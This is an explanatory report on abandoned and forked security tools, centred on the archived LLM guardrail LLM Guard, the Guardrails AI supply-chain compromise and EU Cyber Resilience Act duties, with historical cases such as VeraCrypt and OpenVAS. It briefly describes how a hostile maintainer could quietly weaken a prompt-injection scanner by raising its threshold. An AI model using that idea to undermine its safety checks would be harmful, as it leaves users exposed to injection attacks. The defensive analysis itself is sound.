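People probably trust a safety tool less after its owner abandons it, but most of the evidence is about other software. Some of the developers interviewed in 2023 said they now prefer reliable, maintainable packages to faster or more advanced ones, and the researchers thought this often came from a bad experience with an abandoned package. These preferences were self-reported by a small group who had agreed to talk about abandonment.

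Zhong and colleagues compared deprecated packages that carried an announcement with similar inactive packages. Those with an announcement ended up with about 1.15 fewer dependents on average, counting both gains and losses, so users respond to the news at least a little. They may trust the package less, or they may prefer one that will get new features.

Kim's results suggest that a bad experience doesn't necessarily drive people away. Among changes that named a new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, and developers whose application had broken were no more likely to switch providers than the rest. In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of the changes came late for the first retirement and 73% for later ones. But a company that retires a model usually offers a successor, and Protect AI's open-source users got none.

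None of these studies asked about guardrails, so any loss of trust in guardrails is an inference. LLM Guard's download figures can't confirm it, because they include automated builds. Users who followed Protect AI from Rebuff to LLM Guard and then had to move again have the most reason to be wary. They might now avoid Protect AI's free tools, free guardrails in general, or only those with a single main developer, but finding out would require asking them.

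## Who answers for a flaw in a free safety tool

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI library on PyPI. A company maintains the library, so someone was there to investigate, warn users and publish a clean version. LLM Guard has had nobody assigned to do this since Protect AI archived it, and the publisher of the LLM Guard Rails fork can do it only for the fork.

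### What Guardrails AI did

Security researchers identified the malicious release, version 0.10.1, within about two hours, according to the project's own advisory, which is reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026). PyPI then quarantined the project, which stopped people from installing it. The attacker had used an access token stolen from an employee, according to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*.

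| Pacific time | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May, about 6 pm | Version 0.10.1 appeared on PyPI | The attacker |
| By about 8 pm | Researchers identified it as malicious, and PyPI then quarantined the project | Security researchers and PyPI |
| 10:49 pm | A warning appeared in a public database of malicious packages | Google's open-source security team |
| 12 May | The project published its advisory | Guardrails AI |
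| 13 May, 2 pm | Deadline for invalidating all keys to two of the company's services | Guardrails AI |
| 19 May | The advisory entered GitHub's reviewed database | GitHub |
| 5 June | The CVE record came out, with 0.10.2 listed as safe | GitHub |

The Google warning is OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), and the CVE record is MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026).

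Guardrails AI told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to go back to 0.10.0 and treat the machine as possibly compromised. Because the malicious version stole credentials, users also had to replace every password and key the machine could reach, and check their GitHub accounts for unfamiliar repositories and automated jobs.

The company gave customers of its Guardrails Hub and Snowglobe services until 2 pm on 13 May, 44 hours after the malicious upload, to replace their keys. Cancelling the keys at once would have been safer but would have cut off customers' applications without warning.

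Guardrails AI also checked its own logs and found no sign that user data had left through its systems. The logs didn't cover activity on users' machines, so the advice to replace credentials still applied.

The new release took the longest. The copy of the advisory from 19 May lists no fixed version above 0.10.1, and the first dated record of 0.10.2 is from 5 June. The delay mattered because pip's ordinary upgrade command doesn't replace an installed version with an older one. Until 0.10.2 came out, anyone who still had 0.10.1 had to specify 0.10.0 to go back to it.

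### The same tasks for an archived project and a fork

The table below covers the same tasks for LLM Guard and its fork, and shows which ones a registry or an advisory database can do without the maintainer.

| Task | Guardrails AI | LLM Guard (archived) | LLM Guard Rails (fork) | Can a registry or database do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a report | The company | Nobody through the repository, so the finder has to reach Protect AI or Palo Alto Networks another way | The fork's publisher | Partly: PyPI accepts reports of malware, and databases accept reports of flaws |
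| Stop a malicious release | PyPI | PyPI | PyPI | Yes |
| Issue an advisory | The company | An outside researcher, unless the owner responds | The publisher or an outside researcher | Yes, with more risk of mistakes |
| Publish a fix | The company | Only the owner, under the name llm-guard | The publisher, under the fork's name | No |
| Revoke credentials | The company | The owner, for its publishing accounts | The publisher, for its publishing accounts | Partly: PyPI can block uploads, but can't cancel keys to other services |
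| Warn dependents | The company, through its advisory and its own services | Nobody, beyond what databases provide | The publisher | Partly: a database entry reaches people who run a vulnerability checker |

PyPI could quarantine a malicious version of LLM Guard as fast as it did Guardrails AI's. But a quarantine also blocks the safe versions, so Guardrails AI gave users a command that installed version 0.10.0 from GitHub. If the owner of LLM Guard didn't respond, PyPI's staff would have to determine themselves which files were clean and when to restore them.

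PyPI normally relies on maintainers to help deal with compromised releases. Earlier in 2026, attackers published malicious versions of telnyx and of LiteLLM, which Guardrails AI depends on. PyPI staff contacted both teams and worked with them to replace tokens and remove the bad releases (PyPI, 2026). Both projects then adopted Trusted Publishing, so they no longer depend on a long-lived upload token that someone could steal.

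Protect AI could remove much of the risk to LLM Guard by archiving the package on PyPI too, if it hasn't done so. PyPI blocks new uploads to an archived project, and a stolen upload token wouldn't be enough to unarchive it.

Advisory databases can also publish warnings without the maintainer. Google's warning about Guardrails AI appeared less than five hours after the malicious upload. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) covers an ordinary flaw in how Guardrails AI installed add-ons up to version 0.6.7, and links to a write-up on the note-sharing site Notion. An outside researcher who found a flaw in LLM Guard could get it recorded in a similar way.

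These entries can be wrong, though. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), from the Python community's advisory database, covers the May compromise. Its description names 0.10.0 as safe, but the entry lists that version and every earlier one as affected. A team that went back to 0.10.0 on Guardrails AI's advice could get a false alarm rated 9.6 out of 10. An entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* recommends clearing the cache of npm, the JavaScript registry, which does nothing for a Python package.

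Both mistakes concern a project with active maintainers, so having a maintainer doesn't guarantee an accurate database. But it does give users a reliable place to check, whereas users of LLM Guard would have to choose between conflicting entries themselves.

Only a package's maintainers can publish a fix under its original name. LLM Guard's users can learn from a vulnerability database that version 0.3.16 has a flaw, but they can't get a fixed 0.3.17 from it. A fork's publisher can repair the same code, but the fork needs its own advisory because vulnerability checkers match packages by name.

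### What "as is" licences disclaim

No licence obliges Protect AI or the fork's publisher to do any of these tasks. LLM Guard has an MIT licence and, according to Snyk's *guardrails-ai* page, the Guardrails AI library has an Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences offer the software "as is", so the people who wrote it don't promise that it works, suits any particular purpose or is free of defects. They also disclaim liability for losses it causes, as far as the law allows.

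Users of free software get the code and the right to repair it, but they can't require anyone else to repair it. This is a reasonable bargain, because a volunteer who faced a legal claim every time a scanner missed a card number would probably stop publishing scanners.

A disclaimer generally doesn't affect people who didn't agree to it. John Doe, the customer in the refund example, never accepted LLM Guard's licence. If a scanner fails and his card number leaks, he can complain to the shop, which chose the library and handled his data. The shop's duties to him depend on their contract and on consumer and data protection law. It can't avoid those duties because the scanner was free, and it probably can't recover its losses from Protect AI.

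The same applies to a company that sells software built on free code. If its contract promises security fixes, it has to provide them even when the flaw is in LLM Guard. Apache 2.0 allows a company to sell support or a warranty for the code, but only on its own behalf.

An EU product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products even if they weren't at fault. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) of the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a lack of security updates can trigger this liability.

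### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and hardware that connect to a device or network. It applies to products supplied in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, which can include free products. Signs of commercial activity include charging more for technical support than it costs to provide and using the software as a platform for selling other services. Publishing regular releases doesn't by itself make a project commercial, and neither does receiving money from companies that use the code.

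| Role | Who has it | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Secure design, fixing flaws, reporting attacks and informing users | Yes |
| Open-source software steward | A legal person, such as a foundation, that isn't the manufacturer but gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting | No |
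| Contributor | Someone who adds code to a free project that isn't their responsibility | None | No |
| Non-commercial publisher | Someone who publishes free software without making money from it | None, unless they are a steward | No |

PyPI and GitHub don't become suppliers of a package just by hosting it.

Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They apply when a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, both counted from when it becomes aware. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

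The manufacturer must file a final report on an exploited flaw within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, the deadline is a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and if it doesn't do so in time, the response team may. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The Guardrails AI compromise happened four months before these duties began. It would probably have counted as a severe incident, a category that includes anything that puts malicious code into a product or onto users' systems. If the company had learned of the attack at 8 pm on 11 May, its early warning would have been due by 8 pm on 12 May and its fuller notification by 8 pm on 14 May. Guardrails AI published its advisory on 12 May, so it could plausibly have met both deadlines.

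It is less clear that the company would count as a manufacturer. It also runs Guardrails Hub and Snowglobe. If it uses the free library to attract paying customers to its services, that would suggest commercial activity.

Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must:

- fix flaws without delay for a support period of at least five years, or for as long as people are expected to use the product if that is shorter
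- provide security updates free of charge, except where a business customer has agreed otherwise for a custom product
- state when support ends, at the time of purchase
- give users a contact for reporting flaws
- keep a machine-readable list of the product's components.

The stewards' duties begin on the same day. Those duties include reporting actively exploited flaws, to the extent that the steward is involved in developing the software. The European Union included stewards because much of the free software they support matters for cybersecurity, but it gave them lighter rules to suit their nature as organisations.

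### Archiving, forking and shipping under the Act

The Act's wording leaves several questions open for a project like LLM Guard. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidance on free software, support periods and substantial modification. That guidance may narrow the questions, but courts have the final say.

A company that archives a library has to know whether it was ever the manufacturer of a commercial product. A component meant for use in other companies' products counts as commercial if its original manufacturer monetised it. Protect AI gave LLM Guard away, but it also advertised a commercial version and sold Layer, a related product. Advertising a paid version might count as monetising LLM Guard, even if the free version never earned anything.

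The answer matters less for LLM Guard than for a newer library, because products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Act's requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. LLM Guard's last release was in May 2025, so its owner probably won't have to repair it under the Act.

The reporting duties do cover older products. If LLM Guard counts as commercial and its owner learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, the owner has to notify the authorities and users. The reporting article has no exception for archived software.

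By contrast, the owner of a similar commercial library released in January 2028 would normally have to fix flaws until at least January 2033, even if it archived the library three years after release. An owner that closes its whole business and can't comply has to tell users and the authorities beforehand. A large company that drops only one product would still have to handle that product's flaws.

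A volunteer who forks LLM Guard is probably outside the Act, but only if the fork isn't a commercial activity. The exemption for contributors doesn't apply, because it covers code for projects that are someone else's responsibility, and whoever publishes a fork is responsible for it. An individual can't be a steward either, because a steward has to be a legal person such as a company or foundation.

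Donations don't change this if the volunteer isn't trying to make a profit. Charging companies for support might change it if the fees exceed the costs. It is unclear how the rule would apply to a consultant who maintains a fork for free and gets paid work as a result. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part they changed.

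A company that ships LLM Guard inside a commercial product has the clearest obligations, because under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act it is the manufacturer of the whole product, including the free components. From December 2027, it has to check those components before using them. The EU suggests checking, among other things, whether a component gets regular security updates, and LLM Guard would fail that check. The Act doesn't ban unmaintained components, but a company that uses one has to be able to fix it for the product's whole support period.

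The company also has to report any flaw it finds in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, and share any fix it has written. This could help, since Zhu and colleagues found that most work done in forks never reaches the original project. But nobody maintains LLM Guard, so it is unclear whether writing to Palo Alto Networks would be enough or whether the company should also contact the fork's publisher. Sending a fix to the fork would do more good, because someone there might release it.

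The Act may not cover the shop's refund assistant. It applies to products, and it doesn't cover an ordinary website that doesn't support one. But if the shop offers a phone app that needs the assistant for one of its functions, the service behind the app counts as part of the product.

For guardrails, the hardest question is what counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines one as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include a classifier's failure to catch a prompt injection. Manufacturers generally have to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Every injection classifier misses some attacks, so a literal reading of the rule could keep all of these classifiers off the market.

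It would be more workable to read the Act as treating the classifier as one protection among several and requiring the whole product to be secure enough for its risks. The text partly supports this reading, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. But the Act doesn't make clear whether a manufacturer must retrain a classifier when new attacks get past it, or only fix errors in the code.

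### Handing a project to a stranger

An owner that doesn't want these responsibilities could let someone else take over the project. If Palo Alto Networks gave the publisher of LLM Guard Rails the right to upload to llm-guard, users could get the repaired dependencies through an ordinary upgrade, and advisories would keep working under the same name. But the new maintainer could then send code to every machine that installs llm-guard.

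Mens and Decan (2024), in *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges*, describe two cases in which a new maintainer turned out to be an attacker. In 2018, a developer took over maintenance of the npm package event-stream, then added code to steal cryptocurrency. In the second case, the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression package used in Linux systems, could no longer keep up with the work, and over two years an attacker gained his trust and took over. The attacker added a backdoor, discovered in March 2024, that allowed remote control of affected machines.

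A background check might have helped with event-stream. It would have been less useful for XZ Utils, where two years of helpful work would have counted in the contributor's favor. LLM Guard Rails has a much shorter public record, so although nothing suggests that its publisher has bad intentions, Palo Alto Networks would have little evidence to judge by.

These attacks also differ from the one on Guardrails AI, where someone used stolen credentials. Trusted Publishing makes that kind of theft harder, but doesn't stop a malicious maintainer who has permission to publish. A hostile maintainer might be able to weaken a guardrail without a backdoor, by raising the injection scanner's default threshold. That would let more attacks through, and could pass for an attempt to reduce false alarms.

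Refusing every offer of help can also harm users. Avelino and colleagues found that new core developers often rescue a project that has lost its own. The event-stream and XZ Utils handovers are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often handovers go wrong. An owner that turns away all strangers will avoid a rare disaster but leave many users with software that nobody fixes.

An owner who stops maintaining a tool can still reduce the risk, for example by letting a volunteer propose changes while someone else approves each release. Mens and Decan recommend careful vetting and community package maintenance organisations, which are groups of volunteers that look after abandoned packages. A group can require two people to approve a release, so that gaining one person's trust isn't enough to get it published, but it needs enough active members for the second person to review the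 release properly.

For LLM Guard, it is probably safer to leave the llm-guard package closed and use its PyPI page to direct users to the fork. Users would have to switch packages themselves, which is slower, but nobody would get a new maintainer's code without choosing it. If the fork's publisher builds a longer record and other people join the project, the case for a full handover will be stronger.

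### Recording a tool's status in an inventory

A company can respond to an advisory or an archived project only if it knows which of its products use the tool. It can look this up in a software bill of materials. Owotogbe and colleagues propose that AI bills of materials, which also cover models and datasets, should record whether each testing tool was still maintained.

A company may use a robustness test as evidence that its model is safe, but the tool's name alone doesn't show whether the test was up to date. One recommendation is to record the tool's exact version or commit, the date of the test, the settings and the software the tool ran with. The record should also give the tool's maintenance status, the date someone checked that status and the rule they used to decide it.

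The same idea could work for a guardrail in a live application. An entry for LLM Guard might look like this:

```
Tool:                LLM Guard
Package:             pkg:pypi/llm-guard@0.3.16
Repository:          protectai/llm-guard
Maintenance status:  archived
Rule:                owner set the repository to read-only
Status checked:      25 October 2026
Classifier:          protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2
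Classifier updated:  28 May 2024
```

The last two lines go beyond the proposal, which concerns testing tools. A guardrail needs them because its classifier can be much older than its code.

The date and the rule matter because a project's status can change within months. Judging by the tracking sites, LLM Guard's last commit before a long gap was in early September 2025. Under the 180-day rule, an inventory from January 2026 would have listed it as active, although its last release was eight months old, and a customer who saw only that label could easily have been misled. By April it would have been inactive, and by the end of July it was archived.

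Existing inventories are often unreliable even without this extra information. Mens and Decan cite research in which common tools for generating software bills of materials gave inconsistent results and left out dependencies. They also report that few public GitHub projects had adopted such inventories, though the number was growing. Someone would also have to check each maintenance status regularly, because an old status could be worse than none if readers assume it is current.

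The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials from December 2027, but the bill only has to list top-level dependencies. If the shop's assistant used a package that in turn used LLM Guard, LLM Guard could be left out. The bill also doesn't have to show whether each component is still maintained. It may not have to list the classifier, because the Act defines software as computer code and a model's weights are numbers.

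Customers can ask for more than the legal minimum. A bank that buys a chatbot could require the seller to list the guardrails and classifiers in it, check their status every quarter and report any that their owners have archived. The seller would then be responsible for noticing when a guardrail is abandoned, and the bank would know whom to ask for a replacement.

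## What happened when security tools were abandoned or forked

Protect AI archived LLM Guard only in July 2026, so the long-term effect on its users is not yet known. Conventional security software has a longer record of abandoned and forked tools. In each of the four cases below, the owner stopped offering a tool on the old terms and someone else took responsibility for the code.

| Tool | What ended | Who took over | Wait for fixes | Name | Outside checks |
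|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nessus | Open-source development of new versions, October 2005 | Volunteers, then the company Greenbone, with the fork OpenVAS | Two years to the fork's first release, with bug fixes promised for the old version | New, then changed again | Mainly the fork's own developers |
| TrueCrypt | All development, May 2014 | One consultant, with the fork VeraCrypt | Four days from public notice of two flaws in VeraCrypt, and no fix in TrueCrypt | New | Several independent audits |
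| ModSecurity | The owner's support, from July 2024 | OWASP, a security foundation | No planned gap | Kept | Same repository, so no new code to check on the first day |
| Semgrep | Free use of some rules and features, December 2024 | More than ten rival companies, with the fork Opengrep | No immediate gap, because the original engine stayed free | New | Open code, and founders who compete with one another |

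### Nessus and OpenVAS

Nessus searches a network for computers with known weaknesses. Its scanning engine runs a large collection of tests, each of which looks for one flaw. The engine was open source under the GNU General Public License. On 5 October 2005, its main author, Renaud Deraison of Tenable, announced that Nessus 3 would be free of charge but closed source, while Nessus 2 would stay open and get bug fixes. In *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*, Fyodor (2005) told users of his own scanner, Nmap, about the change and said he wouldn't count on the promise about Nessus 2 lasting long.

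Deraison said the open licence was helping competitors (LeMay, 2005, *Nessus security tool closes its source*). He also complained that "virtually nobody" had helped to improve the engine in six years. By his count, 75,000 organisations used Nessus, so even a very widely used tool can get almost no outside help with its core code.

The engine was easy to copy, and five days after the announcement, *Call to participate* (Brown, 2005) invited volunteers to join a fork called GNessUs, which later became OpenVAS. *GPL Nessus Forks* (Fendley, 2005) listed four open-source Nessus projects on 18 October. Only OpenVAS has stayed active, according to Greenbone, the company that now leads it. Even OpenVAS developers did little more than tidy up in 2006 and 2007, and version 1.0.0 came out two years after the split.

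The tests took longer to replace. Tenable had already started giving paying customers the latest ones first in December 2004, according to LinuxSecurity's *Nessus fork emerges*. The tests also had a separate licence, which made it legally doubtful whether a fork could use them. Edge (2009), in *OpenVAS replacing Nessus in Debian*, calls this the main stumbling block. In 2008 Greenbone and two partner companies threw out several thousand tests because their licences were unclear or incompatible, then wrote new ones. In August 2009, almost four years after the announcement, Debian's Nessus maintainer asked to replace Nessus with OpenVAS.

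That request shows that an experienced outsider found the fork useful, but it wasn't a review of the code. Wiegand (2008), in *Network Security Scanner OpenVAS 2.0.0 Released*, reports that OpenVAS's own developers audited the code they had inherited from Nessus, removed a large amount that was outdated or unused, and reworked the protocol that connects the scanner to its clients. Because the protocol changed, users couldn't combine version 1 and version 2 components.

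Greenbone later had the same complaint as Tenable. Several companies were selling its technology and tests as their own, and only a minority contributed anything back. In 2017 Greenbone took development of the tests in-house and began leaving tests for enterprise products out of the public feed. The software remained open source.

Greenbone also changed the name that year, so the version after OpenVAS 9 is GVM-10, and anyone waiting for OpenVAS 10 would have missed it. Greenbone says "OpenVAS" can now mean a scanner, a set of components, a project, a release or a community.

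### TrueCrypt and VeraCrypt

TrueCrypt was a tool for encrypting files and whole disks, written by anonymous developers. On 28 May 2014, its website began redirecting visitors to a page warning that the software was insecure because it "may contain unfixed security issues". A final version, 7.2, could decrypt existing files but not encrypt new ones. *TrueCrypt abruptly shuts down* (Willis, 2014) notes that this version carried the same digital signature as earlier releases, which suggests that the real developers published it.

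An explicit notice usually helps people leave an abandoned package, but TrueCrypt's didn't identify any flaw. The stated reasons for ending development were that Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP and that later systems had their own encryption. A public audit was already under way, and Böck reports in *The secret TrueCrypt security audit* that it found no severe vulnerabilities.

Forking TrueCrypt was legally risky because its unusual licence was confusing and seemed to let the developers sue even people who complied with it. Help Net Security's *CipherShed* reports that one of the developers also advised against a fork. Mounir Idrassi, a French security consultant, had been working on a fork since 2012. *VeraCrypt a Worthy TrueCrypt Alternative* (Rubens, 2014) reports that he ran it almost single-handedly.

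In September 2015 James Forshaw of Google reported two flaws in TrueCrypt that let someone with ordinary access to a Windows computer gain higher privileges. VeraCrypt had inherited both. On 22 September, *CVE Request* (Idrassi, 2015) publicly asked for identifiers covering both programs. VeraCrypt 1.15 fixed the flaws four days later, but TrueCrypt's users could get the fix only by switching programs.

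Idrassi's request named TrueCrypt as well as his own fork, VeraCrypt. The public entry for the more serious flaw, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2015-7358* (2017), covers both programs and another fork, CipherShed. A vulnerability checker could therefore match any of the three, whereas tokio-tar and its maintained fork have separate advisories. But the entry is dated October 2017, so anyone who relied on it alone would have learned of the flaw two years after it was fixed.

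### What the auditors of VeraCrypt found

Outsiders have examined VeraCrypt much more closely than the other successors. In 2016 the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund paid for an audit by two engineers from the security company Quarkslab. They checked VeraCrypt's code for each flaw that earlier auditors had found in TrueCrypt, then examined the features Idrassi had added.

Quarkslab's *VeraCrypt 1.18 Security Assessment* (2016) found that Idrassi's fixes were correct apart from one small omission. For example, TrueCrypt turned a password into an encryption key by repeating a calculation 1,000 to 2,000 times. VeraCrypt repeats it at least 200,000 times by default, so each guess at a password takes at least 100 times as much computation. Idrassi also repaired a decompression routine that TrueCrypt's developers had copied from another project without its later bug fixes. This repair made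 little practical difference, because an attacker would have needed administrator rights or physical access to the computer to exploit the old bugs.

Other inherited flaws remained in VeraCrypt because fixing them would have required rewriting large parts of the program or made it incompatible with TrueCrypt's encrypted files. Compatibility attracts users to a successor fork, but it can also prevent developers from fixing the original's design.

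VeraCrypt had new problems too. Bédrune and Videau (2016) found a critical cryptographic flaw that first appeared in version 1.18, the version they audited. In all, CIO counted eight critical flaws, three medium-risk flaws and 15 minor ones. The audit took only 32 working days.

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, commissioned another review. Fraunhofer SIT's *VeraCrypt mit leichten Mängeln* (2020) reported no serious security holes but said the code was hard to maintain, as it had been in TrueCrypt. The institute advised companies to consider the developer's long-term prospects before using VeraCrypt widely.

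An audit helps a successor project only if the successor's developers learn the results. The BSI paid two companies to audit TrueCrypt in 2010 but did not publish the report for nine years. It said that it had tried to tell TrueCrypt's developers but that they weren't interested. Idrassi told Böck that nobody had ever told him about the report, and Böck found bugs in it that were still unfixed in both programs. Developers of LLM Guard forks could miss information in the same way, because users reported the classifier's mistakes to Protect AI and not to any fork.

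### VeraCrypt's dependence on one developer, and two other forks

VeraCrypt is still maintained twelve years after TrueCrypt ended, but it depends heavily on Idrassi. In mid-January 2026 Microsoft closed the account he used to sign Windows drivers. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft suspends VeraCrypt and WireGuard signing accounts blocking Windows updates*, he received an automated message saying that his organisation had failed verification checks, with no way to appeal. Current versions of Windows accept only signed drivers, so he couldn't publish VeraCrypt updates for them. heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* later reported that a solution was in sight.

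VeraCrypt's *Release Notes* (2026) list no releases between 30 May 2025 and 9 June 2026. The closed account can't explain the first seven months of that gap. The June release fixed a flaw, introduced by VeraCrypt's own developers, that could reveal that a hidden encrypted volume existed. Some people use hidden volumes so that they can plausibly deny having them. If the 180-day rule applied to releases, VeraCrypt would have counted as inactive from late November 2025, yet it had two more releases in autumn 2026.

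The project is also hard to join. *Bridging the Gap between Usable Security Research and Open Source Practice* reports that seven professional developers struggled to compile VeraCrypt. The researchers wrote a guide and offered interface improvements, but community members worried that the changes might weaken security. That caution is understandable after the XZ Utils backdoor, but it makes Idrassi harder to replace.

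CipherShed, like VeraCrypt, started from TrueCrypt's code and could have attracted the users TrueCrypt left behind. AlternativeTo's *CipherShed* page lists it as discontinued, with no releases since September 2017. A third fork, Trusted Disk, came from Sirrix, one of the companies that had audited TrueCrypt for the BSI. Böck says Sirrix promised to publish the source code but never did, so outsiders can't check it as they can VeraCrypt's.

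Of the four Nessus projects on Fendley's list and the two open TrueCrypt forks, two are still active. The true survival rate is probably lower, because forks that stop early are hard to find. Still, these cases show that available code and obvious demand aren't enough to keep a project going. VeraCrypt may have outlasted CipherShed simply because Idrassi had a head start and kept working.

### ModSecurity's engine and its rules

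ModSecurity is a web application firewall, which checks requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Its engine reads each request, and separate rules tell the engine what to look for. A very simple rule might be:

```
SecRule ARGS "@contains <script" "id:1001,phase:2,deny,status:403"
```

With this rule, the engine searches the values a visitor submits for the text "<script", which can be the start of an attempt to run code in other visitors' browsers. If the engine finds it, it rejects the request with error 403. Someone can write such a rule without knowing how the engine parses a request, and the engine's developers don't need to know about every new attack.

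The main free collection of rules is the OWASP Core Rule Set. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, already maintained the rules while the security company Trustwave owned ModSecurity, the web application firewall (WAF) engine that ran them. In August 2021 Trustwave said it would end its support for ModSecurity. The Core Rule Set project wrote in *Talking about ModSecurity and the new Coraza WAF* (2021) that a rule set "is nothing without a WAF engine to run it". But its developers also had an alternative engine, Coraza, so they could have kept their work useful even if ModSecurity had disappeared.

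Trustwave set the end date at 1 July 2024, giving users almost three years' notice. OWASP offered to take over in autumn 2021 and find sponsors, but the two sides hadn't reached an agreement by that December. They announced one in January 2024 and began the transfer on 25 January, five months before the deadline. The transfer avoided a planned gap in support, but it doesn't show how quickly OWASP's developers fixed flaws afterwards.

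F5 NGINX, which sold a version of ModSecurity for its web server, ended that product on 31 March 2024, partly because of Trustwave's announcement. Trustwave's commercial rules also ended, and the handover didn't help customers who used them because it covered only the engine.

ModSecurity kept its name when its repository and documentation moved to OWASP, though OWASP ModSecurity warned that some of the documentation was outdated. OWASP had the accounts and code but still needed people to maintain them. OWASP Core Rule Set's *Welcome the newest addition to the OWASP family* (2024) said the new project would first focus on building a community of developers, and ModSecurity invited interested developers to a meeting in Belgium that June.

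### Semgrep and Opengrep

Semgrep, which searches source code for security mistakes, also has an engine and rules. In December 2024 the company behind it changed the licence on its rules and moved several features of the free version to its paid service, according to SecurityWeek's *Endor Labs and Allies Launch Opengrep, Reviving True OSS for SAST*. It also renamed the free version from Semgrep OSS to Semgrep Community Edition. The company's chief executive said the aim was to stop rival services from using the tool in their own products, CyberScoop reports.

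More than ten of those rivals launched Opengrep about six weeks later (Babu, *Security Rivals Unite to Launch “Opengrep” Following Semgrep Clampdown*, 2025). They copied the engine, and their principles include making development decisions collectively (DEVOPSdigest, *Opengrep Open Source Project Launched*, 2025). One founder argued in Aikido's *Launching Opengrep* that Semgrep's change had damaged trust in open-source projects generally.

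The founders also had a commercial interest in a free engine, and The Stack's *Semgrep “rug pull” triggers fork storm* reports accusations that some of them hadn't been good open-source citizens. Neither point makes the fork less useful, because companies that sell products built on an engine have a strong reason to keep paying for its upkeep, and competitors have a reason to check one another's changes.

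A fork that depends on corporate backers may end when they lose interest. A speaker in FOSDEM's *Forked Communities* (2025) said that OpenSearch, Amazon's fork of the search software Elasticsearch, at first depended mostly on Amazon employees. It was "really just another company project," the speaker said, until Amazon gave it to the Linux Foundation. Opengrep began with a wider group of backers, but it's impossible to know from its launch announcement how many of them will still fund developers in five years.

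### Could a guardrail classifier change hands like a rule set?

LLM Guard is divided similarly, with scanner code as the engine and patterns and classifier weights as the rules. LLM Guard Rails copied the engine easily, as OpenVAS did, but keeping the detection up to date is harder.

A classifier's weights can easily pass to a new owner, as those of Laiyer's classifier did. To improve the classifier, the new owner would also need the training data, which Protect AI has only partly identified.

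A classifier is also harder to correct than a rule set. If a Core Rule Set rule blocks harmless requests, a maintainer can look up the rule by its number and edit it, and the edit won't affect most other requests. Retraining a classifier to fix one mistake can change how it classifies any other text, so the maintainer has to retest the whole classifier.

Greenbone could delete thousands of tests with doubtful licences and keep the rest running. That solution would work less well for a trained model. A maintainer can delete training examples of doubtful origin from the dataset, but the existing weights still reflect them, and removing their influence normally means training a new model.

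Some of the most useful examples of missed attacks and false alarms may never leave the original owner, because users who report them may send real prompts that contain customers' names or business secrets. Protect AI couldn't simply publish those prompts, and a foundation that received them would have to keep them confidential.

Retraining is probably more demanding of people's time than of computing power. The Core Rule Set's maintainers also have to keep up with new attacks and false alarms, but each correction is a readable change that one volunteer can propose and another can review.

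The best equivalent of a shared rule set might be a shared collection of labelled texts, with clear licences and no private data. Developers of several guardrails could use it to train and test their own classifiers, as different engines can run the Core Rule Set. Attackers could read it too, so maintainers would have to withhold some test examples. The collection would also need regular additions, or every classifier trained on it would go out of date at the same time.

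### A foundation and one surviving AI tool

IBM gave the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) to LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI foundation, in June 2020. ART reached the foundation's "graduated" stage in February 2022, according to Owotogbe and colleagues. It was one of the five robustness tools with recent commits in January 2026.

ART survived under the foundation, but there is no way to know whether it would also have survived if IBM had kept it. The project was already active before the move. In the study's data, 99 of the pull requests opened in 2019 are closed, compared with 296 for 2021, the first full year under the foundation, and 60 for 2024. The early rise can't be treated as evidence that the foundation helped without also treating the later fall as evidence against it.

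The other tools don't settle whether foundation support helps a project survive. Four of them, three from universities and one from a company, were active even though the study mentions no foundation supporting them. Of the six company tools besides ART, however, four were inactive and one was archived, as one would expect if foundations helped. But those five were much smaller than ART. None had more than 16 contributors or 400 commits, while ART had 109 contributors and more than 13,000 commits. A big project is more likely to survive and also more attractive to a foundation, so survival and foundation support could be correlated even if the support made no difference.

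A fairer test would compare projects that a foundation accepted with similar ones that it narrowly rejected. Until someone does that, the practical benefits are better supported. A foundation can hold a project's name, repository and publishing accounts, so the project doesn't lose them when a company changes its plans. The project still has to find developers, as ModSecurity's transfer showed.

### Where LLM Guard differs

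The biggest difference between these projects is funding. The BSI supported early work by the companies that later founded Greenbone, and Greenbone went on to sell products based on OpenVAS. More than ten companies backed Opengrep from the start. No company is known to fund LLM Guard Rails. Businesses that still use LLM Guard could share the cost, as Opengrep's founders did, but they would first have to find one another.

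Users of the older tools had also had more time to build up knowledge of them. TrueCrypt was ten years old when it ended, and Trustwave had maintained ModSecurity for more than a decade. LLM Guard was not quite three when Protect AI archived it. A young tool can still be handed over successfully, as ART was when IBM gave it away at about three years old.

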